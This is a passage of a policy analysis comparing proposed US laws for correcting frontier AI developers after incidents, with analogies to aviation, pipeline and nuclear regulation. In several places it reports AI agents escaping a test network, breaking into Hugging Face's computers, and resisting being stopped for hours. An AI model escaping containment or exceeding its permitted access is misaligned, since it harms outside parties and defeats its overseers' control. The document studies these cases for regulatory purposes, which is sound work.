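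Verifiers would have some reason to be strict. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had ignored adequate advice. This rule might also encourage verifiers to write long lists of precautionary recommendations, which would make the important ones harder to pick out.

The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The under secretary could raise this threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing, the bill could fail to cover some dangerous models.

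### Trahan's November revision

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated bill and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The update would let officials order specific corrections, which could fill the gap between a verifier's advice and an emergency halt if officials could use the power before a catastrophe was imminent. With that power, they could have told OpenAI to add the second block after the July attack without interfering with the rest of its testing.

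Trahan had not published the full text of the revision by 29 November, and its effect will depend on the wording. A power that officials could use after any reportable loss of control would resemble the NRC's power over nuclear plants. If Trahan kept the original trigger, the revision would mostly make explicit what section 8 already allows through its conditions.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three main proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Without such standards, a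 corrective order would have to spell out exactly what the developer must do, as the court required of the FTC in *LabMD*.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) describes its main terms. Developers would have to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, under rules due 90 days after enactment. They would have 15 days to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security. Homeland Security could respond by ordering them to slow or stop the system, but only after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence agencies. A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million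 a day.

This is mainly a power to halt, though requiring developers to build and maintain a way of stopping a system also changes their procedures. That change is useful, given that OpenAI took hours to stop the agent that escaped in September.

The bill probably would not have covered the attack that prompted it. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses), and the agents were taking part in a test. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and the prototype was unreleased. Finally, the operator must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A prototype would not meet that threshold, and neither would a model in its first weeks on the market, unless regulators count it together with its predecessors.

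Homeland Security could still argue that the attack is covered, because the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, which were not part of any structured test, and one of the two models may already have been on sale. The EU is having the same argument about tests and escapes, but the wording of the American exclusion would make it harder for Homeland Security to win.

Lieu and Moran have a good reason to exclude tests. Developers routinely ask models to attack simulated targets, and a duty to report every successful attack would overload the department with reports and might discourage testing. Lieu and Moran could instead exclude only events that stay inside the test environment, and drop the requirement that the system be on sale. The FRONTIER Act is closer to this approach. It excludes deception that a developer deliberately provokes in an evaluation, but has no such exclusion for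 loss of control.

### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

Rep. Sara Jacobs' office announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed in early December. The bill's sponsors are two Democrats, Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the three main ones.

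The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could also require companies to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

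The oversight requirement is the closest thing to a corrective power in the draft. CAISI could use it before any accident, for example to tell developers to have a person supervise every test of hacking agents. Evaluators already working inside OpenAI might also have noticed the June warnings without waiting for the company to recognize and report an incident.

The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. Hugging Face could presumably have sued OpenAI under it. Liability would give developers a strong reason to isolate their tests. However, a court would usually award money long after the event, and the developer would decide how to fix the problem.

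The Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately after enactment, but most other measures would take effect 18 months later. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. Until then, officials could stop a model but would mostly have to rely on the developer to fix it. The sponsors could shorten the delay for simple requirements, such as isolating test machines, even if federal evaluators and safety standards take longer to put in place.

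Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the same period. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, based on assessments by independent verification organizations. Officials could refuse to approve a new model until OpenAI had repaired its test network, using approval as the FAA did with the 737 MAX 7. But they would have to wait until OpenAI wanted to release a model. In July the agents escaped before the prototype had reached that stage, and approval to release a model does not necessarily cover how a company tests it. The general power in all three bills to block dangerous models might help, but it is again a power to halt a model rather than to order changes to a company's procedures.

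### Other proposals

Several narrower bills would not have let anyone order a developer to change its procedures after the July attack. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up testing before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. The Stop Rogue AI Act, announced by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop ways to find and control AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Organizations could learn from such guidance but would not have to follow it.

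Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI. Under a ban, developers would have no superintelligent systems whose safety procedures needed correcting, but the ban would do little about poorly isolated tests of AI that remained legal.

Representative Pramila Jayapal would instead require every AI company to hold a federal charter, like a national bank. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies would need a new charter every ten years and that Congress would have to approve the charters of companies worth $1 billion or more. Companies would have to use isolated government facilities to prove that their high-risk systems are safe. The proposal is still an outline.

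### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal regulation would make CAISI's testing a condition of releasing a frontier model, and would rely on private assessors and liability for severe harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an annotated copy of the blueprint, objects that the testing requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. It suggests that government assessors might be quicker and more independent than a new private industry, since only about five leading companies would need assessment. It also notes that OpenAI reduced liability to a single principle.

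About a month after OpenAI published the blueprint, its own agents escaped during a test. Testing before release would not have prevented that accident. More testing gives agents more opportunities to escape, so every proposal for it also needs rules about isolation.

In late November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further and called for standards to keep people in control of AI. They proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). This would put conditions on progress, but it would not by itself give an official the power to correct a faulty network.

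Anthropic circulated a confidential draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The draft would let the government block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Outside evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

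Requiring the government to go to court first would protect developers from an order like the one Commerce sent Anthropic in June, but it could leave dangerous agents running while lawyers prepared the case. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first, then gives the developer a hearing, followed by a court case. That sequence makes more sense in a real emergency, though a judge could probably rule on a short halt sooner than the 45 days the bill allows.

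Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a stronger plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November. The plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Evaluators inside the company might have caught the early escapes, and the power to block training would let the government act before a model's release, as the July case required.

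David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford to comply with rules that may keep out smaller competitors. But it is a weaker objection to a corrective order against a large developer after an accident, because that developer bears the cost.

### State laws and other objections

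As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing, or incident reporting. Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the clause and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

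None of the three areas clearly includes an order to repair a fault, so a state might still have been able to give its own officials that power. Its attorney general could also have opted in to receive the federal incident reports. But the state could not have required its own reports or audits, so it would have depended on federal officials for much of the evidence.

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The draft would have imposed a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two industry groups among its supporters, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, criticized it. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft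 the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but considered it worse than nothing as written because of its effect on state law.

Trahan's revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would also leave stronger state laws in place. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". It could be hard to tell which of two ordered corrections is more protective. If California told a developer to cut off its test machines entirely and Commerce told it to keep a monitored connection so that staff could stop a run remotely, each could claim that its order was safer.

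The technology industry wants a single national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of that is extra tax revenue, because the group assumed that overriding the laws would speed up the use of AI. The estimate also covers AI laws in general, so it is little help in estimating the cost of making a few frontier developers correct their procedures after accidents.

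Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a group that supports private verifiers, argued in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases that the technology changes too fast for Congress to write perfect rules and freeze them. TSA's experience with pipeline passwords supports this. Freedman's point is a good argument for orders that specify results and expire on a set date, and for letting verifiers work out the technical details. It leaves open what should happen when a developer rejects a verifier's advice.

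### The prospects of passage

Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before then. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

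The Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They will probably find it easier to pass a bill than before, but President Trump could veto it. If every seat is filled and every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need the support of about 30 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

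Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He prefers companies to police themselves, an approach he built into the September accord. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that advocates of compulsory audits say self-policing is becoming riskier as models do more work on their own and grow harder to understand. The July attack gives them some support, since OpenAI missed the warnings despite having strong commercial reasons to keep its agents under control.

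| Proposal | What would allow officials to act | What they could order | Would it have reached the July attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | An imminent catastrophic risk | A halt or restriction, with conditions that can require a repair | It covers internal models, but the risk was probably not imminent or large enough |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Depends on the final text | Specific corrections, and blocking a dangerous model | Probably, if the trigger is lower than in the original |
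| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Failure to meet federal standards, or an unacceptable danger | Human oversight, limits on growth in capabilities, and halts | Probably, through evaluators inside the company, but most powers start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | A developer's application to release an advanced model | Refusal of approval, which could be used to press for a repair | Probably only once OpenAI wanted to release the prototype |
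| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident outside structured testing | A slowdown or shutdown | Probably not |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Proof to a court of an imminent catastrophic risk | Blocking the model | Probably not, for the same reasons as the original FRONTIER Act |

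## Risks for AI developers

A power to order corrections could harm developers even if the officials using it mean well, and some of its side effects could make AI less safe. Congress could write safeguards against most of these risks into the law, but many of those safeguards would slow the agency down.

### Ordering the wrong repair

After an incident, officials often have to act before anyone knows the cause. The FAA did so after the Lion Air crash and relied on pilots to cope with faulty software. TSA told pipeline companies to reset passwords on equipment that could not always accept new ones. Officials could misjudge AI models even more easily, because developers cannot always explain what a model did.

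The government has already made a serious technical mistake about an AI developer. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, relying largely on the belief that the company could still access its Claude models after the military had installed them. The government later backed away from this claim, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and nobody now disputes that Anthropic lacks such access. The Pentagon did not give the company a proper chance to respond before it acted, though a single technical meeting might have exposed the error.

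An order that is correct when issued can become outdated. In the hypothetical escape, the agency might allow the test machines to contact only twelve listed addresses. A year later, the developer may have changed suppliers, and a stranger may own one of the old addresses. The developer would then have to either follow a list it knew was unsafe or violate the order.

The agency could reduce both problems by issuing two orders. The first would contain the immediate danger and expire after perhaps 30 days. The second would follow the root cause analysis, state the required result, and let the developer propose a method. Waiting for the analysis would delay the permanent fix by weeks, and officials would need more time to judge a developer's own method than to check compliance with a list of required steps. If the investigation ran late, the agency would have to renew the first order or let it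 expire.

### Looking less hard for incidents

A developer that expects every incident report to lead to a corrective order has a reason to search its logs less carefully, or to classify what it finds as normal behaviour. No one has measured this effect among AI developers because the idea of giving them corrective orders is too new, so the best evidence comes from aviation.

In 1997 a freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports. Airlines complained, and the accident investigators stopped giving the regulator extra information. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to a presentation by Christensen of the regulator (2007). Dekker and Laursen write that elsewhere, too, reports rise steeply when a system becomes confidential and can almost stop when a court case threatens to expose the people who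 made them.

In 2001, Denmark made it compulsory to report aviation incidents, but barred officials from disclosing the reports or using them to prosecute the person reporting. After two years there was "a clear improvement in reporting", according to a paper published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency.

The voluntary reporting system that NASA runs for the FAA dates from the 1970s. In October 1974 a United Airlines flight had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA flight 514 that December, but United shared the information only within the company. The FAA started the programme in spring 1975 and soon brought in NASA, because it expected people to report more freely if the FAA never learned their names.

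FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how the protection works. Each report has a strip with the sender's name. NASA stamps the strip, returns it as proof of filing and normally keeps no copy. If the FAA learns of a violation from a source other than the report, it may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

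- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot reported to NASA within ten days of the violation or of learning about it.

NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

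Reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) rose from about 400 a month in its early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. This is good evidence that people trust the system, though air traffic also grew and filing became easier. The increase does not show how many incidents people still leave unreported. By the end of 2023, NASA had sent 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA cannot order anyone to act on them, but after one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted marking that pilots might miss in bad weather.

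Many airlines also run their own programmes, in which a committee from the airline, the FAA and usually a union reviews employees' reports and agrees on corrections, generally without punishing the employee. Airlines can send copies of these reports to NASA.

These schemes protect people from punishment but do not exempt an airline or manufacturer from having to fix something. The FAA explicitly plans to correct hazards it learns about through NASA. An AI law could make the same distinction by waiving fines for incidents a developer reports promptly, while leaving the agency free to order a repair. The waiver would need exceptions for serious misconduct. European aviation law, for example, does not protect people who deliberately break rules or gravely neglect an obvious risk, as the Finnish regulator Traficom explains in *Just culture*.

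Anonymity would be harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but there are only a few frontier developers, and a description of a model's behaviour may reveal who built it. Anonymity would also cause delays. NASA's analysts take up to five working days to screen aviation reports, though they forward urgent ones sooner, and an agency that received a report without a name would have to identify the developer before it could send an order. Waiving fines would not cause a delay, but a developer would still have some reason to avoid discovering a fault that was expensive to repair. The agency would also need to penalize concealment and check that developers were monitoring their models properly.

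### Secrets in government hands

To find the cause of a model's escape, officials might want network diagrams, records of earlier attacks and access to its weights. If one agency collected this from every frontier developer, a hostile government could break into that agency instead of attacking each company.

In January 2024 hackers broke into an online system where CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, stored chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken the data, but in June it warned companies that the hackers might have had access to it. CISA still held this information even though Congress had let its authority to regulate the plants' security lapse in July 2023.

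In the Danish case, a freedom of information law opened the files, not hackers, so an AI statute would also have to define which records the public may see. Too much secrecy causes other problems. For example, pipeline companies could not freely share TSA's directive with their contractors.

Officials could avoid much of the danger by examining weights and sensitive logs on the developer's own machines and taking away only their findings. Travel and security clearances would delay the start of an investigation, perhaps by days, unless the agency already had cleared inspectors. The agency could also delete material it no longer needed. NASA destroys its original aviation reports after processing them, but an agency that issues binding orders must keep enough evidence to defend them in court.

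### Small firms and powerful incumbents

Many compliance costs are about the same for large and small companies. Suppose an order requires people to watch every test of a hacking agent around the clock, which costs $3 million a year. That is 0.06% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $5 billion, and 10% for one with revenue of $30 million.

The opinion newsletter Amuse on X argues that a halt could destroy a small developer, because investors and engineers would leave before it could win its case. This is plausible, although the newsletter gives no measured costs. It is also a reason to order corrections rather than halts, since a small company can often keep working while it makes a specific repair.

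The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the problem by reserving its most expensive duty, hiring a licensed verifier, for companies with billions of dollars in revenue and AI spending. An exemption based on size makes less sense after an accident, because a small company's AI agent can do as much damage as a large one's. The agency could instead give smaller firms more time or technical help, but extra time would leave the weakness unfixed for longer.

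The charge of "regulatory capture" is that the biggest developers will end up directing officials, though developers usually worry that officials will bully them. The newsletter reports that Vice President Vance said in September he was uneasy that frontier companies were the ones asking for rules. It also cites a Washington Examiner report that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing parts of the FRONTIER Act.

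Corrective orders could encourage regulatory capture. After an accident at a small developer, officials who lack expertise might ask engineers at the largest companies what good practice is, then order every developer to follow it. Rivals would have to adopt a method suited to the largest companies' systems, and any hidden flaw in it would spread to every developer.

An order that sets only the result would let a small developer use a cheaper or better method. The agency would have to judge several methods, which takes longer than requiring everyone to use one, but it could require a common temporary fix in the meantime. The newsletter proposes a similar approach for audits, setting only the result and requiring written reasons whenever an assessor rejects a developer.

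### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Officials can also use a security power to win an unrelated dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

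On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. He threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, and said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic publicly refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. The Pentagon wrote its justification afterwards in a four-page memo.

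The ultimatum was in effect a demand that a developer weaken its safety rules. A government could use a loosely written corrective power for the same purpose, so the law should let it order only changes that reduce a specified danger.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, with opposite results:

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
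|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 USC 3252 | 41 USC 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon retaliate for speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the lack of a prior hearing unlawful? | Yes | Not enough to overturn the decision |
| Result | For Anthropic, with a permanent injunction | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

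The difference over motive comes from the wording of the statutes. The second statute covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the D.C. Circuit held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks met this definition. The judges said the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that this reading could cover ordinary commercial features, such as a software company's ability to cut off customers who do not pay. Judge Henderson, who dissented, feared that the government could now target any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked.

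The two courts disagree about whether the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that the Pentagon had tolerated the company's advocacy for years and kept negotiating. But in its own memo, the Pentagon said the risk had grown because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which makes the California court's reading more convincing. Hegseth had also threatened to treat the company as essential to national security days before he called it a danger.

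The Pentagon had a legitimate concern. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it does not explain why a company that makes aircraft parts for the Air Force should have to stop using Claude in its unrelated civilian business.

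Both rulings remain in effect, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, while the California injunction blocks the wider ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

Court review gave Anthropic limited protection. The D.C. Circuit resolved ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the court excused the Pentagon's failure to follow required procedures as harmless error. Even on an expedited schedule, the case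 took 200 days from petition to judgment, according to the dates in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April, the court had refused to suspend the exclusion while the case was pending.

A corrective-order law could require officials, before issuing any order, to sign a finding that names the incident, the danger and the evidence. Writing the finding might take a day, judging by the length of the Pentagon's memo. A hearing beforehand would take longer. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon could not wait for one, partly because war with Iran began within days of the dispute, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Congress could let the agency act first and require a judge to review the order within a week or two. This would not delay the order, but officials would have to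 defend their evidence while still investigating.

Political misuse could occur even without a new corrective power. Officials based both the June export-control order and the Pentagon's designation on laws written for other purposes, and Bullock argues that they improvise without due process because they lack a proper statute. Still, a new law would give the government another way to pressure developers unless it also limited the existing ones. An analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly warned of "potential weaponization" of the government's early access to models against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

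### Free speech

In the California case, the protected speech was Anthropic's public criticism, not Claude's answers. Dozens of people who work on AI told the court that the Pentagon's actions discouraged professional debate about AI's risks. A power to order changes to safety and security procedures could have the same effect if developers thought criticizing the agency would lead to an order. Officials would then hear less about dangers they need to understand.

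An order about a model's behaviour raises a harder question, because a developer could argue that deciding what its model will say is a form of expression. It might cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to display as expressive. Whether the argument succeeds probably depends on the order. An order to close a network connection has little to do with speech. An order to block a model from giving instructions for attacking a power station restricts what the model says, but the government could point to a specific danger. An order to stop a model criticizing the president would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

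Orders to disclose information are easier to defend in court. Elon Musk's AI company xAI is challenging a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data, and a district court refused to block the law. According to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, the appeals judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November and cited earlier decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. A victory for California would help an agency defend compulsory incident reports, but it would not settle whether officials can dictate a model's answers.

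The agency could lower the legal risk by defining the harm it wants to prevent instead of banning a subject. An order to "block working attack code for this type of controller" is easier to defend than one to "block discussion of power stations", and it lets engineers ask how to protect a power station. Lawyers and engineers would need extra time to agree on such wording. Under a broader order, the developer would probably block many harmless questions, as Anthropic's new classifier did in July.

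## What the government agency would need

Most of the safeguards for developers require skilled agency staff. If an order specifies only a result, for example, the agency's engineers have to judge whether the developer's method achieves it. Without such people, officials would have to prescribe a standard fix or accept whatever the developer proposed.

### Five tasks

To correct a fault, an agency has to detect it, investigate it, draft the order, verify the repair and decide when to lift the order. For the hypothetical escape, this would take roughly the following:

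| Task | Staff | Access | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Engineers on call day and night | Incident reports, and records showing how hard the developer looks for incidents | Constant cover |
| Investigating | People who have run similar AI systems | Logs, network settings, the agent itself and the developer's engineers | Weeks of specialists' time |
| Drafting | Engineers and lawyers working together | Enough detail about the test machines to predict side effects | Delay while they check the wording |
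| Verifying | Inspectors who can try to get out of the test network | The machines, preferably without warning | Computing time and repeat visits |
| Lifting | An official who must decide by a deadline | The inspectors' results | Small, if the order set clear criteria |

Keeping one engineer on duty at all hours to answer an emergency line would take about six people and cost about $2.1 million a year. A year has 8,760 hours, and NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) assumes that an employee spends 1,481 of them on the agency's direct work. IFP, a think tank, puts the full cost of a technical specialist in government at about $350,000 a year. An investigation that took five engineers 300 hours each would use about one person's working year, or another $350,000.

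Verification also requires interpreting test results. IFP points out that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's output to learn whether the model failed a task or the test was flawed. An agency may also lack access to a model, as CISA did when it still could not use Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release.

### Regulators without enough people

GAO reported in December 2018 that TSA's pipeline security branch had shrunk from 14 posts in 2013 to one in 2014. TSA also had no workforce plan to identify the skills it needed, such as cybersecurity. The Colonial attack came less than three years later. TSA had added staff by then, but its unworkable password rule suggests it still had too few people who knew pipeline equipment.

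In 2017 the Government Accountability Office found that the Select Agent Program had hired more staff and improved their training, but still had gaps in both areas. The program was also not fully independent, because it inspects laboratories belonging to the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, which run it. In Great Britain, a separate health and safety agency does this work. An American AI regulator could have a similar conflict if its parent department used the models it inspected.

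The FAA is short of inspectors. According to Yamat (2026), an audit found that it had too few staff to oversee maintenance at United Airlines properly, and that it sometimes held virtual inspections when it should have sent somebody. The transportation department's deputy inspector general told a House hearing in March that the shortage makes it hard to complete all required inspections (Bloomberg Government, *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns*, 2026). An inspector on a video call sees only what the airline's employee points the camera at, and checking a developer's network remotely would have the same weakness.

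### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA has long made up for its lack of staff by letting Boeing employees approve designs and issue certificates on its behalf. In 2019, a panel of international aviation regulators counted about 45 FAA staff overseeing about 1,500 of these employees. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than anybody at the FAA, and the agency could hardly hire 1,500 replacements.

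But these employees still work for Boeing. The inspector general's 2021 report, as quoted by World of Aviation, confirmed that some engineers had worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that the FAA was still struggling to deal with allegations of undue pressure on staff in Boeing's factories.

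The Boeing case also shows why an agency needs to decide early how a restriction will end. The inspector general asked the FAA to set measurable criteria that Boeing must meet before it can issue airworthiness certificates again. According to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee, the FAA agreed to do so by 30 September 2025. But the FAA renewed Boeing's general authority to act on its behalf for three years from 1 June, four months before the criteria were due.

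### What AI regulators have to spend

The NRC's budget for fiscal year 2026 is $971.5 million, and it expects to recover $818.8 million of that, or 84%, from the companies it regulates. It charges $337 an hour for specific work such as inspections and collects the rest in annual fees. For 2027 it has requested $892.3 million and 2,606 full-time posts, 196 fewer than in 2026, according to the NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2026).

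The administration recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It received $10 million for 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. At IFP's figure, that would pay for about 28 specialists and leave nothing for computing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts the center's budget at about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. The institute has more than 100 technical staff. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but several of its units promote the use of AI instead of supervising developers.

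IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. Those tasks cover testing, standards and monitoring, so the estimate doesn't include the cost of issuing or enforcing orders. Inspecting a company's network also takes different skills from testing what a model can do, and the fault in the hypothetical escape was in the network.

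Members of Congress disagree about how much money CAISI should get. A House bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis would provide $20 million a year, but the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The June draft of the Great American AI Act authorized the larger amount and let CAISI charge fees to large developers. If five companies split the $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million, or 0.4% of revenue for a company that brings in $5 billion.

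Fees would spare taxpayers the expense, but politicians can still limit them. To carry out Executive Order 14300, the NRC has capped what it charges for certain safety reviews, so it must cover the excess from other funds if a review runs long. A similar cap would work poorly for AI investigations because nobody knows at the start how long finding the cause will take.

### New models every two months

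Anthropic brought out Mythos Preview and OpenAI brought out GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, and both companies had released successors, at least to selected customers, by the end of June. Suppose a developer produces a new model every two months. The last column shows how many it would have released before a lasting correction was ready:

| Incident | First binding response | Lasting correction | New models by then |
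|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air crash | 9 days | 25 months, for the redesigned software | 12 |
| Colonial Pipeline attack | 3 weeks | 15 months, for a directive companies could follow | 7 |
| Discovery of live anthrax from Dugway | No immediate order to all laboratories | 20 months, for the new rule | 10 |
| Fukushima accident | 12 months | 17 months, for guidance on the order about power loss | 8 |

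If an AI agency acted as quickly as the FAA and TSA did, its first orders would come in time to deal with a developer's current model, but its lasting corrections would come after the developer had replaced that model several times. The delay matters a good deal for an order that specifies a safeguard for one model, since the next model may not need the safeguard or may get around it. Orders about procedures are less affected, because a developer may use the same test network for many models.

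### Private verifiers

Under several of the bills, licensed private verifiers would do much of the checking. Verifiers can pay well and hire quickly. But the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes an arrangement in which developers would hire their own verifiers, as companies hire financial auditors. There are only about five frontier developers, so a verifier that lost one client might lose a fifth of its market.

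CAISI could revoke the licence of a verifier that was not independent or used obsolete methods. To do this, it would need experts who could recognize a poor assessment, so it could not leave all the technical work to the verifiers. The draft would also protect verifiers from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited, which would remove one of their reasons to be careful.

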